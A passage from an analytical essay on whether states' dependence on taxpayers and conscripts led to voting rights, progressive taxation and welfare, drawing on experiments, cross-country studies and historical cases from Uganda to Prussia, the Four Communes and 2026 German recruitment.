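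On average, citizens in the grant game punished leaders who passed on less than 408 shillings out of 1,000. The tax raised this threshold by 13 per cent, to about 460, and by about 30 per cent in the groups with the most experience of paying taxes. The sample was young, and many participants had no recent earnings, so the average may understate how strongly working adults would react. But punishing an anonymous stranger in a laboratory is much easier and safer than confronting a minister.

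Martin's result suggests that taxes can make people demand more of government even when they have no leverage. Uganda's graduated tax, which all adult men had to pay or face prison, may have had this effect. Martin reports that many local observers think people became less politically engaged after the government abolished it.

### Tax money, oil money and hidden taxes

If people demand more because they feel that public money is theirs, they might feel the same way about money from other sources. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Owning It*, using laboratory games in Uganda and Ghana and a national survey experiment in Uganda. People with a stronger sense that public money belonged to them were more willing to hold leaders to account for it. This feeling is normally weaker for oil and aid than for taxes, but simple messages telling people that oil or aid money was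 theirs strengthened it and made them about as demanding as they were over taxes.

People's sense of ownership may not always be easy to change. Alvarado (2024) ran a survey experiment in Peruvian districts that receive mining fees, and found it easier to influence people's sense of ownership over taxes than over the fees. Low awareness of taxes also made it harder for people to feel that tax revenue was theirs. Politicians can also try to weaken this sense of ownership. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, for example, has publicly called the country's oil "my oil".

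Taxes included in prices are especially easy to overlook. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, in *Do Indirect Taxes Bite* (2020), compared direct taxes, such as those on income and property, with indirect ones, such as value-added tax and excise duties. In laboratory games in Uganda, both kinds of tax made people more willing to punish leaders when the taxes were equally visible. Making the indirect tax harder to see greatly reduced its effect. The researchers argue that people notice a sales tax when it is new. In Ghana, for example, the introduction of value-added tax led to widespread protests. But the researchers also argue that people gradually come to think of the higher price as normal, and that they pay it to a shopkeeper rather than an official.

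Most tax revenue worldwide now comes from indirect taxes. In the Ugandan survey, only 7.5 per cent of people said they paid income tax, although nearly everyone pays tax when they shop. A government can therefore depend heavily on ordinary people's money without them thinking of themselves as taxpayers. Weigel suggests that undemocratic governments may choose less visible taxes to avoid political pressure. In Kananga, the property tax made non-payers as demanding as payers, so the government faced a lot of extra pressure for each franc it collected.

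### Do governments give more?

Local governments sometimes respond to angry taxpayers. In 2012, the Ugandan town of Lira stopped collecting rubbish from its market, where traders paid fees to sell their goods. By Martin's account, the traders dumped buckets of refuse in front of City Hall, complained that the town was misusing their taxes and threatened to do the same at councillors' houses. The town quickly resumed collection, though the threats make it hard to say how much its need for the traders' fees mattered. The same year, investigators found that nearly $20 million in foreign aid had disappeared from accounts in the prime minister's office, but newspapers reported no protests about it.

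A government with other revenue can also get rid of the tax instead of improving its services. Uganda abolished the graduated tax after it became a rallying point for the opposition. Taxpayers won a tax cut rather than better schools or more say in government.

Weigel cites three studies as evidence that Latin American local governments are less corrupt and spend more on public goods when more of their revenue comes from taxes. In *The Political Resource Curse* (2013), Brollo, Nannicini, Perotti and Tabellini studied Brazilian municipalities, whose federal transfers jump when their population passes certain thresholds. Towns just above and just below a threshold are otherwise much alike. The larger transfers led to more corruption and less educated candidates for mayor. This is good evidence that windfalls can do harm, but it doesn't show that raising the same money in taxes would have had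 better results.

*Tax Me, but Spend Wisely?* (Lucie Gadenne, 2017) compared how Brazilian municipalities used local taxes and federal grants. Municipalities that joined a programme to help them collect more of their own taxes used the extra revenue to improve school buildings and facilities. Extra federal grants had no detectable effect on local infrastructure, although municipalities were just as free to decide how to spend them. Luis Martínez found a similar difference in Colombia, where additional property tax revenue improved local services more than additional oil royalties did.

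Municipalities chose when to join the Brazilian programme, so some mayors may have joined because they already planned to improve their schools. Mayors in Brazil and Colombia also have to win elections, so even if the taxes caused the improvement, these studies support the claim that governments spend tax money better when citizens can already vote them out. They do not show that a government's need for taxes would get people the vote.

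Comparisons between countries come closer to testing that claim. In *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004), the political scientist Michael Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to test two versions of it. People might rebel against high taxes, in which case taxes as a share of income should predict moves towards democracy. Or they might object to getting little in return, in which case taxes relative to government services should predict them. For example, two governments might each collect a fifth of national income in taxes, but one spends only that amount while the other also has oil revenue and spends twice as much. People in the second country then pay half as much tax for each unit of government spending. Ross found that higher taxes relative to services tended to make countries more democratic, while higher taxes relative to income did not.

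Paler's experiment gives little support to this explanation at the individual level. If people mainly resented paying for poor services, the bad news about Blora's spending should have provoked the taxed group more than the untaxed group, and it did not.

Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018) re-examined the question using newer and more complete data on government revenue, and found that countries relying more on taxes tended to be more democratic. The kind of tax may matter too. In De la Cuesta and colleagues' data on 195 countries from 1980 to 2018, greater reliance on direct taxes went with less corruption, while indirect taxes had little or no such association. But honest and competent governments probably find it easier to collect income tax, so low corruption may partly explain the reliance on direct taxes.

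In *The Non-Democratic Origins of Income Taxation* (2015), Isabela Mares and Didac Queralt show that many countries adopted an income tax while few people could vote. This is hard to reconcile with the view that broad taxation requires broad consent. They attribute these early adoptions largely to conflict within the elite, because landowners who dominated politics could use an income tax to shift some of the tax burden onto industrialists. When Britain reintroduced its income tax in 1842, most men could not vote, and most of them earned too little to pay the tax.

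When Prussia adopted a modern income tax in 1891, its electoral system tied political influence to tax payments. The system sorted voters into three classes, each of which paid a third of the direct taxes and chose a third of the electors who picked members of parliament. A few rich men could thus have as much influence as the lowest class, which contained the large majority of voters. Prussia kept this system until the revolution of 1918.

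## Conscription and the right to vote

Prussia weighted men's votes by the tax they paid, but in principle it conscripted rich and poor alike. Conscription is a kind of tax that takes people's time, and sometimes their lives. A state that needs millions of infantrymen has to bargain with farmhands and factory workers as well as people with money. If the need for soldiers produces rights, those rights should therefore extend to much poorer people than the rights that war taxes produced.

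Conscripts can't refuse to serve, but they still have some leverage because it is easier to force a man into uniform than to make him fight well. He can desert, surrender early, or do the least his sergeant will accept. The argument that states exchanged votes for military service rests largely on these forms of refusal.

### Railways and armies of millions

For most of history, rulers could not have used an army of millions because they could not have fed one. Supplies had to be carried, so armies mostly ate what they found on the way. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, argue that railways made it possible to feed much larger armies and that the telegraph let generals command them.

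They compared the wartime armies of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. After 1859, when France used railways on a large scale in its Italian campaign, these armies were on average about 2 million men larger, and the share of the population in uniform was 2 percentage points higher. They found no similar jump after the French Revolution, which many historians see as the origin of the mass army. After 1970, as missiles and other precision weapons spread, wartime armies shrank again. Much of this pattern comes from the two world wars rather than a steady trend.

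States conscripted soldiers because no treasury could pay millions of them market wages. Men accept service more readily when their richer neighbours have to serve, and governments gradually stopped the well-off from paying substitutes to serve in their place. States depended on masses of ordinary men as soldiers for only about a century, and changes in technology began and ended that period.

### Why soldiers might want a vote instead of a promise

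Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, model a country in which a rich elite governs and the poorer majority fills the army. Fighting hard costs a soldier *e*, in danger and exhaustion. Officers catch only a fraction *p* of the men who shirk. The elite can offer soldiers a stream of future payments worth *B*, which a man loses if an officer catches him shirking. Leaving aside the discount for having to wait, he fights hard only if

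*pB* ≥ *e*.

If officers catch one shirker in five, the payments have to be worth at least five times what fighting hard costs him.

The elite would gladly promise this much during a war, since defeat would permanently cost it part of its income. But soldiers can punish a broken promise only by refusing to fight hard in the next war, which may seem far away after a long peace. Ticchi and Vindigni therefore separate the tense period just after a war, when another is fairly likely, from settled peace, when it is not. An elite might keep paying through the tense period and then stop. Soldiers can foresee this, so they don't believe the promise and don't fight hard.

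Giving poorer men the vote avoids this commitment problem. Once they are a majority of voters, they can tax the rich themselves, whether or not war threatens. The elite has to act against its own interest only once, soon after the war, while it still fears the next one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that satisfying the soldiers would cost the elite 400 in the long run, whether it pays them voluntarily or they vote to tax it. Suppose also that the elite will lose the next war if it breaks its word. The chance of that war, discounted for delay, is 60 per cent just after the last one and 25 per cent in settled peace.

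| Cost of losing a war | Expected cost of breaking a promise just after a war | Expected cost of breaking it in settled peace | What the elite does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 125 | Concedes nothing |
| 1,000 | 600 | 250 | Extends the vote |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 500 | Pays the soldiers and keeps power |

With a cost of 1,000, the elite would keep a promise just after the war (600 is more than 400) but break it later (250 is less), so only the vote will persuade soldiers to fight. With a cost of 2,000, the elite is still afraid enough to keep paying in settled peace, so soldiers believe its promise and it doesn't need to share power. The elite therefore grants the vote when the danger is moderate, but provides benefits without the vote when the danger is extreme.

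Ticchi and Vindigni use this to explain why Germany, with few natural borders, gave its people social reforms but little power, while Britain and the United States, protected by water, extended the vote. The explanation is ingenious, but they have no separate measure of how much danger each country faced. France shared a border with Germany and had just lost a war to it, yet by 1875 France was a republic in which all men could vote. They also assume the elite can never take power back. Germany, Italy and Japan all extended the vote around the end of the First World War or soon after, and by the late 1930s all three were dictatorships or under military domination.

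### Forty-seven extensions of the vote

*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) is the broadest test of the link between conscription and the right to vote. It starts with 9,480 country-years and excludes those in which all of a country's men could already vote. In the remaining 1,371, governments extended the vote to poorer men 47 times, first in Portugal in 1834 and last in Brazil in 1985.

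Countries were more likely to extend the vote when they fought a war with conscripts, but conscription on its own made no clear difference. In a given year, a country with conscription had an estimated 11.9 per cent chance of extending the vote if it was at war and a 2.3 per cent chance if it was at peace. Without conscription, the chance was about 1.5 per cent whether or not the country was at war. Ingesson and colleagues based these estimates on the 837 country-years for which they could also account for income, economic growth, urbanisation, land ownership and revenue from oil and minerals. They measured war in the previous year, so the estimates also count extensions just after a war. The result held when they used wars in the same year and when they compared each country only with itself.

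They found no other effects. Conscription was not linked to reforms that gave the vote only to women, whom states hardly ever conscripted. In 6,317 country-years that began under authoritarian rule, it did not make a transition to democracy more likely, even right after a war. It also did not protect democracies from coups. Argentina had conscription when its army overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and conscripts helped carry out Chile's coup in 1973.

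Ingesson and colleagues think these results favour exchange over threat. If rulers were mainly afraid of armed men, they should have been most afraid just after a war, when the troops no longer had a foreign enemy to fight. They should also have conceded more than the vote, for instance by letting parliament choose the government. The vote alone looks more like something given in exchange for service, because a government can give it specifically to the men it conscripts.

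I think both reasons are only suggestive, since in Ticchi and Vindigni's model an exchange also takes effect just after the war, and a frightened government might offer the vote because it is the easiest concession to make.

About 87 per cent of the 837 country-years had conscription and only 14 per cent followed a year of war, so the data also probably include no more than a couple of dozen cases of war without conscription for comparison.

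The size of the war may also affect whether states extend the vote. Asal, Conrad and Toronto found in *I Want You! The Determinants of Military Conscription* that states at war with other states are more likely to conscript. Governments that need conscripts are often fighting bigger wars than those that don't, and big wars also bring strikes, shortages and new taxes. The political scientist Adam Przeworski found that the size of armies made no difference to when countries extended the vote.

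War could also lead to wider voting rights without any bargain with soldiers. Vesperoni and Wärneryd (2016), in *Democracy and International Conflict*, argue that poorer voters favour more military spending because they pay less of the tax for it. A rich elite that wants to look formidable abroad may therefore give them the vote to commit the country to a larger army. The paper's main example is Britain, which had no conscription when Disraeli said in 1872 that he had trusted working-class voters to support the empire.

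### Sweden, Britain and the American voting age

If conscription won men the vote, the vote should have come soon after it. The conscription dates for every country here except Sweden come from Onorato and colleagues, who count conscription as universal once property owners have no formal exemption and nobody can pay someone to serve in their place.

| Country | Universal conscription | Nearly all men can vote in national elections | Gap |
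|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1916 | 1918 | 2 years |
| Sweden | 1901 | 1909 | 8 years |
| Russia | 1874 | 1917 | 43 years |
| Japan | 1873 | 1925 | 52 years |
| Prussia/Germany | 1813 | 1871 | 58 years |
| France | 1905 | 1848 | Vote came 57 years earlier |

Sweden comes closest to an explicit exchange of military service for the vote. Groups of farms had each maintained a soldier until 1901, when Sweden replaced this system with much longer compulsory training for young men. Campaigners demanded "one man, one vote, one gun". The reform of 1909 gave nearly all men the vote for the lower house, but excluded those who had not done their military service or paid their taxes. Sweden had not fought a war since 1814, so the exchange took place in peacetime, which one would not expect from Ingesson and colleagues' results. Workers had also held a general strike for the vote in 1902, and conservatives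 accepted the reform only together with proportional representation, which protected their seats.

Asal and colleagues describe a British tradition, going back to the English Civil War, of exempting men with the vote from forced military service. That exemption ended in 1916. Two years later, Parliament gave the vote to all men over 21 and to many women, though women's war work is only one of several explanations for their inclusion. The electorate grew from 8 million to 21 million. David Lloyd George, who was prime minister in 1918, wrote in 1923 that conscription had made people see how unjust it was to send men who could not vote to war.

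The details of the 1918 Act support him. Servicemen could vote from age 19, and most conscientious objectors lost the vote for five years. The cross-party conference that proposed the main terms reported in January 1917, before the Russian Revolution, so fear of a similar revolution can't explain those terms. But the Act also gave the vote to men in Ireland, where the government had not imposed conscription. The old rules also posed a practical problem, because they required a fixed period of residence and soldiers abroad would have dropped off the register.

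Canada's government used the vote more selectively. In 1917, before an election over conscription, it gave the vote to everyone in the armed forces, including nurses, Indigenous soldiers and men under 21. It also took the vote away from many citizens born in enemy countries. The government was giving the vote in exchange for service, but it was also choosing voters who were likely to support it.

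In the United States, Congress lowered the draft age to 18 in 1942, and campaigners soon argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. Georgia lowered its voting age the next year, but the country as a whole did not follow until the Twenty-sixth Amendment in 1971, after the Korean War and most of the Vietnam War. By then students were protesting on a large scale, and a Supreme Court ruling had left many states facing the expense of separate voter rolls for federal and state elections. The amendment also gave the vote to young women, who were not subject to the draft, and 18-year-olds kept the vote after the draft ended in 1973.

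Politicians still use the argument in countries without conscription. When the British government announced in July 2025 that it planned to lower the voting age to 16, ministers pointed out that 16- and 17-year-olds could already work, pay taxes and join the armed forces. Few of them enlist, and the army does not normally send anyone under 18 into combat. Britain could easily manage without their service, so the argument appeals to fairness rather than to their bargaining power.

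### Conscripts without power

Prussia had conscripted some of its men since at least 1740, and it made conscription universal in 1813, during the wars against Napoleon. Under a law of 1814, men owed five years in the army and its reserve, followed by fourteen in the militia. Ticchi and Vindigni connect this to the abolition of serfdom in 1807 and other reforms that followed Prussia's defeat at Jena, so peasants did gain something, but not much political power. All men over 25 could vote for the new German parliament in 1871, which Ingesson and colleagues cite to support their argument. Ticchi and Vindigni treat the same country as a case of reform without democracy, because the parliament couldn't choose the government and Prussia kept its three-class voting system. Both papers can be right only if a vote counts as a gain even when it gives people little control.

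Prussia's experience in the First World War illustrates the commitment problem. At Easter 1917, with the army under great strain, the Kaiser promised to reform Prussia's voting system after the war. In May 1918 the lower house, elected under the three-class system, rejected equal suffrage. Prussian men got an equal vote only after defeat and revolution that November. The May vote gives little reason to think a victorious Germany would have kept the promise, though Ticchi and Vindigni suggest it might have.

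Russia introduced universal conscription in 1874 without creating a national parliament. The tsar conceded one in 1905, after defeat by Japan and widespread strikes, peasant risings and mutinies. Two years later, with order restored, his government changed the electoral law to favour landowners. It mobilised around 15 million men in the First World War without giving them an equal vote. Russian soldiers had more influence when they disobeyed orders, in 1905 and 1917, than when they served.

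Japan's government introduced conscription in 1873, sixteen years before the country had a constitution. Its announcement called military service a "blood tax", and peasants in several regions rioted. At the first national election in 1890, only about 1 per cent of the population could vote. Conscripts won wars against China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, and most of them still had no vote. Nearly all adult men got the vote in 1925, when parliament also passed a law against radical political movements. Japan's wartime need for soldiers did not quickly bring them the vote, even though they fought well. A government has little reason to give conscripts the vote if they already fight hard out of patriotism, fear or discipline.

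### Colonial soldiers and the Four Communes

Colonial governments also needed soldiers but faced far fewer constraints on how they ruled. More than a million Indians served overseas in the First World War. In 1917 Britain promised gradual progress towards self-government, and its 1919 reforms gave a small, mostly propertied minority the vote for provincial councils with limited powers. That same year, troops under British command killed hundreds of people at Amritsar in Punjab, the province that had supplied the most recruits.

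About 2.5 million Indians served in the Second World War, and India became independent in 1947. Independence also followed decades of mass protest, a naval mutiny in 1946 and the near-exhaustion of Britain's finances, which makes it hard to see it simply as a reward for war service. Britain had relied on Indian soldiers and police to hold India as well as to fight abroad, and by 1946 it could no longer be sure they would obey. The prospect of disobedience gave Indians leverage, rather than their service in the war.

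French West Africa allows a closer comparison, because two groups from the same colony fought in the same war. People from the Four Communes, four coastal towns in Senegal, had long been able to vote for a deputy in the French parliament, but officials disputed whether they were full citizens. In 1914 they elected Blaise Diagne, the first Black African deputy. Diagne asked France to conscript his constituents into its regular army on the same terms as Frenchmen. Parliament agreed in 1915, and a second law in 1916 confirmed that they and their descendants were French citizens.

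France recruited far more soldiers from the countryside, often by force. Villagers hid or fled, and in 1915 and 1916 a large revolt broke out in what are now Burkina Faso and Mali. In 1918 Diagne led a campaign that raised more than 60,000 men. Its promises included easier citizenship for decorated soldiers, but very few received it. Most rural West Africans remained subjects, under a separate legal code that let officials punish them without trial.

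France needed the rural soldiers more because there were so many of them. The townsmen did better because they already had votes, a deputy who could bargain for them and a legal claim that parliament only had to confirm. Their small number also made them easier to satisfy. So military service strengthened a claim that already had political support, while the rural soldiers, who had no representatives, gained little from much larger sacrifices.

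Fighting for France did not guarantee colonial soldiers their pay or an equal vote. In December 1944, French forces at Thiaroye, near Dakar, shot dead dozens of West African soldiers who were demanding back pay after returning from German prison camps. France made all its colonial subjects citizens in 1946, but many could not vote on equal terms until 1956.

### When governments cannot refuse

About 180,000 Black soldiers served in the Union army during the American Civil War. Republicans argued that these men had earned the vote, and the Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 barred states from denying it on grounds of race. The party also supported the amendment because it needed Black votes in the South. Southern states later took the vote away from most Black men, including the sons of veterans.

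During the First World War, the writer and campaigner W. E. B. Du Bois urged Black Americans to put aside their grievances until Germany was beaten. Hundreds of thousands served in segregated units. Southern states did not restore Black citizens' right to vote, and in 1919 white mobs attacked Black neighbourhoods in many cities. Veterans were among those lynched that year.

In March 1948, as Congress considered a new draft, the labour leader A. Philip Randolph told senators that he would advise young Black men to refuse to serve in a segregated army. President Truman ordered equal treatment in the armed forces that July. Randolph's threat wasn't the only pressure on Truman, who also faced a close election in which Black voters in northern cities mattered. Still, Randolph set conditions on Black service and got more for it than Du Bois, who had set none. The order did nothing for voting rights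 in the South, where most Black people had to wait until 1965 to vote.

*Fighting for Rights* (Krebs 2006) tries to explain why some minorities succeed with claims based on military service and others fail. A government faced with such a claim can deny that it has treated the group unfairly, justify the treatment, make excuses or give in. Krebs argues that it may have to give in when it has no other answer that the public will accept. He calls this rhetorical coercion because an argument can force leaders to give in without persuading them.

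This requires a public that can hear the claim and punish the government for ignoring it. It also requires a political language that treats citizenship as something people earn by serving the community, since otherwise leaders can easily find grounds to reject the claim. Colonial soldiers usually failed to meet the first condition because voters in London and Paris seldom heard from them. In the American South, white politicians could openly defend racial exclusion to a largely white electorate without political consequences. Krebs adds that governments sometimes keep minorities out of the army altogether, partly because they understand the force of these claims.

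Krebs's main example of success is the Druze, a small Arabic-speaking religious community in Israel whose men the state conscripts. By his account, they used their service to win better treatment, while Israel's Christian and Muslim Arab citizens, most of whom do not serve, gained little with other arguments. Yet young Druze interviewed for *The Druze in the Army* (Halabi 2024) described continued discrimination alongside a stronger sense of being Israeli. In 2018 the Israeli parliament passed a law that reserved the right to national self-determination in Israel for the Jewish people. Druze officers and veterans led large protests against it, citing their military service, but parliament left the law in place.

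## Taxes on the rich and welfare spending during and after the age of mass armies

Governments can also reward soldiers with benefits, such as pensions, housing and college places, and tax richer people to pay for them. In the twentieth century, the countries that fought the world wars did both on a huge scale. Wartime armies then shrank from about 1970, which gives a rough test of what happens to benefits when states need far fewer soldiers.

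### The conscription of wealth

Conscription takes much more from some people than from others. A young labourer may lose his life, while an older factory owner stays at home and perhaps profits from war contracts. Scheve and Stasavage (2010) argue in *The Conscription of Wealth* that this imbalance led people to demand heavier taxes on the rich. Many people think it fair in peacetime for everyone to pay the same rate, but once the state has drafted men to fight, a higher rate on the rich can seem like a way to restore equal treatment.

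Canada, an example in Scheve and Stasavage's *Taxing the Rich* (2015), entered the First World War with a volunteer army and funded the war with tariffs, consumption taxes and debt. The finance minister was still rejecting an income tax in April 1917. The government announced conscription in May, unions and the left called for the "conscription of wealth", and in July the government introduced an income tax bill.

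*Taxation as Compensation*, a book review by Hemel, gives the book's figures for the First World War. The top rate of income tax rose from 4 per cent in 1913 to 63 per cent in 1920 in countries that raised mass armies, and from 10 to 17 per cent in countries that did not. The difference was smaller in the Second World War, partly because countries that stayed out also raised their rates steeply.

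Using data on 20 countries over two centuries, Scheve and Stasavage estimate that a mass war typically raised the top rate by 15 to 17 percentage points. One of their models, which works in five-year steps, has roughly this form:

*top rate now* = 0.79 × *top rate five years ago* + 15 (if the country was fighting a mass war five years ago) + other influences.

In this model, a war that lasts one step initially adds 15 points to the tax rate on the rich. Without another war, about 12 of those points remain after five years, 9 after ten and 7 after fifteen.

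Scheve and Stasavage found no evidence that extending the vote raised taxes on the rich. According to Hemel, top rates in 1900 were on average lower in countries where all men could vote than in other countries. But in Scheve and Stasavage's five-year model, a mass war raised the top rate more under left-wing governments (about 27 percentage points) than under others (11 points). War also seems to have had a larger effect in democracies, though that difference is clear in only one of their two main models.

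Top tax rates can be misleading because a very high rate may apply to only a handful of people. Scheve and Stasavage also cite estimates of Britain's total tax burden, which include taxes on goods.

| Annual income | Share paid in tax, 1913 | 1918 | 1937 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 5.4% | 9.9% | 10.4% | 19.1% |
| £1,000 | 5.2% | 16.9% | 11.8% | 32.2% |
| £10,000 | 8.0% | 42.5% | 39.1% | 68.3% |
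| £50,000 | 8.4% | 50.6% | 56.7% | 90.7% |

In 1913 a skilled worker earning £100 paid a share of his income in tax about two-thirds as large as that paid by a man earning £50,000. By 1941 the rich man's share was almost five times the worker's, but the worker's had also more than tripled. Inflation added to the burden on ordinary earners by pushing their wages over the income tax threshold. Torregrosa-Hetland and Sabaté Domingo, in *Income tax progressivity and inflation during the world wars*, find that inflation helped turn a "class tax" into a "mass tax" in Sweden, Britain and the United States.

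### Fairness, bargaining power or a need for money

Scheve says in Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs* that the most financially desperate countries were not the ones that taxed the rich most. This is evidence against the explanation that governments taxed the rich simply because war is expensive and the rich had the most money. He and Stasavage also classified speeches about income tax in the British Parliament. According to Hemel, the share of fairness arguments that presented the tax as compensation for some other inequality rose from under 6 per cent before the First World War to 62 per cent during it.

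Hemel doubts that these arguments caused the tax rises. The category includes complaints about taxes on consumer goods, which have nothing to do with conscription. The sacrifices of young soldiers would also justify higher taxes on everyone at home, including clerks and shopkeepers. Hemel suggests that ordinary people may instead have had more bargaining power, because they could supply the young men that armies needed and the rich could not. This explanation is close to the exchange mechanism, but it does not easily explain why tax rates stayed so high for decades after the wars.

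Tchaouchev (2025), *The Costs of War*, helps to separate these explanations in Britain between the wars, because war debt was a national problem but some places had lost many more men than others. The study matched the home addresses of 839,626 dead soldiers to constituencies. For each extra percentage point of local conscripts killed, left-wing parties gained about 0.47 points of the vote. Members of parliament for the worst-hit places were also more likely to support progressive taxes, and the link was strongest among Conservatives, who traditionally opposed direct taxation.

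Britain did not need an army of millions in the 1920s, so these voters could not have bargained over their service. Their influence came from elections. Tchaouchev does not rule out that the government also needed the money. In his model, debt alone can raise taxes on the rich, because in a very unequal country a party can collect more money for each vote it loses by taxing them. War deaths also do not always help the left. Tchaouchev cites research on Germany that links local deaths in the same war to votes for the extreme right.

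Governments also had reasons to limit taxes on the rich. Haffert (2019), in *War mobilization or war destruction?*, finds that countries whose factories and housing were heavily damaged raised taxes on the rich much less than other countries that mobilised. In West Germany after 1945, the state needed people with capital to help pay for rebuilding, and politicians worried that high taxes would leave too little money for it.

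### From army medicals to the GI Bill

War led to welfare programmes in several ways, some of which began in peacetime. One was through medical examinations of recruits, which showed armies how unhealthy many young men were. Between 1897 and 1901 the British army turned away nearly half the recruits it examined in cities such as York, Leeds and Sheffield, and alarm at this helped bring in school meals and medical inspections for children. In Japan, 40 per cent of young men failed the army's physical examination in 1935. Army leaders pressed for a health ministry, and by 1938 Japan had a welfare ministry and a national health insurance law. The government wanted healthier future soldiers, but it did not give them more political power.

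During the Second World War, governments made promises to keep people working and fighting. The Nazi government promised Germans the world's biggest welfare state after victory, but they could not vote Hitler out if he broke his promise. In Britain, the Beveridge Report of 1942 proposed social insurance for the whole population. British voters could hold politicians to this promise, and in 1945 they elected a Labour government that carried out much of the plan.

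Governments could also fear soldiers they no longer needed. At the end of the First World War, Britain introduced a temporary payment for unemployed ex-servicemen and extended it to civilians. Ministers feared what would happen when the payments ended, and in 1920 they gave most manual workers unemployment insurance. This fits the threat mechanism better than the exchange mechanism, because the army was sending these men home.

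War could also increase welfare spending without any bargain or threat. Governments had to support millions of widows, orphans and disabled men. The wars also left governments with tax systems that could raise far more money than before, and with voters who were used to paying higher taxes. When military spending fell, they could use part of the revenue for pensions and hospitals.

The GI Bill, which the US Congress passed in 1944, came close to a direct payment for service. It paid veterans' tuition and living costs for one year of education plus a month for every month they had served, up to four years in all. It also guaranteed home loans and gave unemployed veterans $20 a week for up to a year. By 1956, 7.8 million veterans had used the education benefits.

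*Blindly Discriminating* (Althoff and Szerman, 2026) estimates the GI Bill's effects by comparing men just old enough for the wartime draft with men just too young. Eligibility raised white men's college completion by 9.5 percentage points, from about 9 per cent. Black men had no comparable gain, though they became much more likely to complete vocational training. Many of the vocational schools were fraudulent, and the training did not raise Black men's earnings. The study finds no similar effects for the First World War, whose veterans received no such subsidy, which suggests that the benefits mattered more than military service itself.

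The law did not mention race, but segregationist politicians had made sure that federal officials could not supervise the state agencies that ran much of the programme, and local counsellors steered Black veterans away from college. But Turner and Bound, in *Closing The Gap Or Widening The Divide*, find that Black men born outside the South did make substantial educational gains. The United States had needed both Black and white soldiers, but what each group got for its service depended heavily on political power at home.

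Some countries built large welfare states without fighting. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and built one of the most generous. The United States mobilised 16 million people for the second but never delivered the rights to housing and medical care that President Roosevelt proposed in 1944. Sweden's strong Social Democratic party probably explains its welfare state better than war does. But Sweden did prepare to fight, and an allowance it created for the families of mobilised soldiers later became a general family allowance.

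### After the mass army

If benefits had depended mainly on the need for soldiers, they should have shrunk once that need fell. Top tax rates did fall a long way, but the timing does not closely match the end of conscription. The rates below are the top statutory rates of national income tax, excluding surcharges. In 1978 the American rate of 70 per cent applied only to unearned income such as dividends and interest, because a separate rule limited the tax on earnings to 50 per cent.

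| Country | Conscription ended | Top rate in 1978 | 1990 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1960 | 83% | 40% | 45% |
| United States | 1973 | 70% | 28% | 37% |
| France | 2001 | 60% | 57% | 45% |
| Germany | 2011 | 56% | 53% | 45% |

Britain and the United States gave up conscription first and had cut their top income tax rates much more deeply by 1990. Yet Britain still had a top rate of 83 per cent eighteen years after its last call-up. The United States cut its rate from 91 to 70 per cent in the mid-1960s, as it was drafting more men for Vietnam. Germany reduced its rate to 42 per cent by 2005, while it still had conscription. South Korea, which still conscripts most young men, has cut its top rate from about 70 per cent in the mid-1970s to 45 per cent.

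Scheve and Stasavage's explanation is about mass wars rather than peacetime conscription, so the dates don't have to match. As the world wars receded, fewer politicians in Britain and the United States talked about equal sacrifice, and the left had no equally persuasive argument to replace it. That would fit the slow fading in their model.

In the same decades, growth also slowed, inflation rose, trade unions lost members, and money could move abroad more easily. Scheve and Stasavage doubt that globalisation explains the tax cuts, since they found no correlation between capital controls and top rates of personal income tax. They also point out that politicians had warned since the nineteenth century that taxes would damage economic growth, so this concern was not new. These points weaken two rival explanations but leave others, such as the decline of unions.

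No established democracy took the vote away from men when it stopped conscripting them, and several lowered the voting age around that time. Public social spending in the mostly rich countries of the OECD rose from roughly 15 per cent of national income in 1980 to a little over 20 per cent in the mid-2020s. Governments cut some benefits, especially for the unemployed, but ageing populations pushed up the cost of pensions and health care. Much of that money goes to people who are too old to fight and have stopped working, though they vote in large numbers and many paid contributions for decades.

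This history counts against the idea that people keep a right only as long as the state has the need that first produced it. It can't show that rights would survive if states stopped depending on their citizens altogether, because governments still needed workers and taxpayers after they stopped needing mass armies. It also gives only weak evidence about what caused the tax cuts, because the rich democracies all stopped fighting mass wars at about the same time, which leaves no similar countries that kept fighting them to compare against.

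### Recruiting soldiers in 2026

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made European governments want more soldiers again. Lithuania and Sweden had already brought back conscription in the 2010s. Latvia followed after the invasion, and Croatia restarted compulsory training in 2026. Denmark extended its draft lottery to women in 2025 and decided to lengthen service from four months to eleven.

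Germany has tried to attract volunteers first. Since January 2026 the government has written to people turning 18, and men have to answer a questionnaire about their fitness and willingness to serve. Volunteers earn about €2,600 a month before tax and can get help with the cost of a driving licence. *Germany cannot find enough soldiers* (Williams, 2026) reports that the government had contacted nearly 300,000 young people by 18 June but had only 530 confirmed enlistments. The government wants 260,000 soldiers by 2035, which would take average growth of about 7,800 a year, but the army grew by only 3,082 in 2025.

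Recruitment then seems to have improved. Wiegold (2026), in *Bundeswehr-Personalstärke laut Pistorius im Oktober 2026 über 190.000*, reports that the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, put the army's strength in October 2026 at just under 192,000, the highest since Germany suspended conscription in 2011. German law sets a target range for the army's size, and compulsory service is ruled out for now if the army is within it. The top of the range for 2026 is 190,000, which is also the bottom of the range for 2027. Young Germans' reluctance to enlist can therefore push the state to offer better pay, but it could also lead to conscription.

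German recruits can already vote, so the government offers them wages and training instead. These go only to people who enlist, whereas higher taxes on the rich could benefit the whole class that soldiers come from. Germany has also changed its constitution to let it borrow heavily for defence, which reduces the immediate need to raise taxes.

Drones have changed the fighting in Ukraine but have not removed the need for large armies. Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament, estimated in early 2025 that drones caused about 70 per cent of casualties on both sides. They let fewer soldiers watch a longer stretch of the front, but people still had to fly and repair them, bring up supplies and hold positions. President Zelensky said in January 2025 that Ukraine had 880,000 soldiers, several times as many as before the invasion. Ukraine might have needed even more without drones, but nobody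 has a reliable figure.

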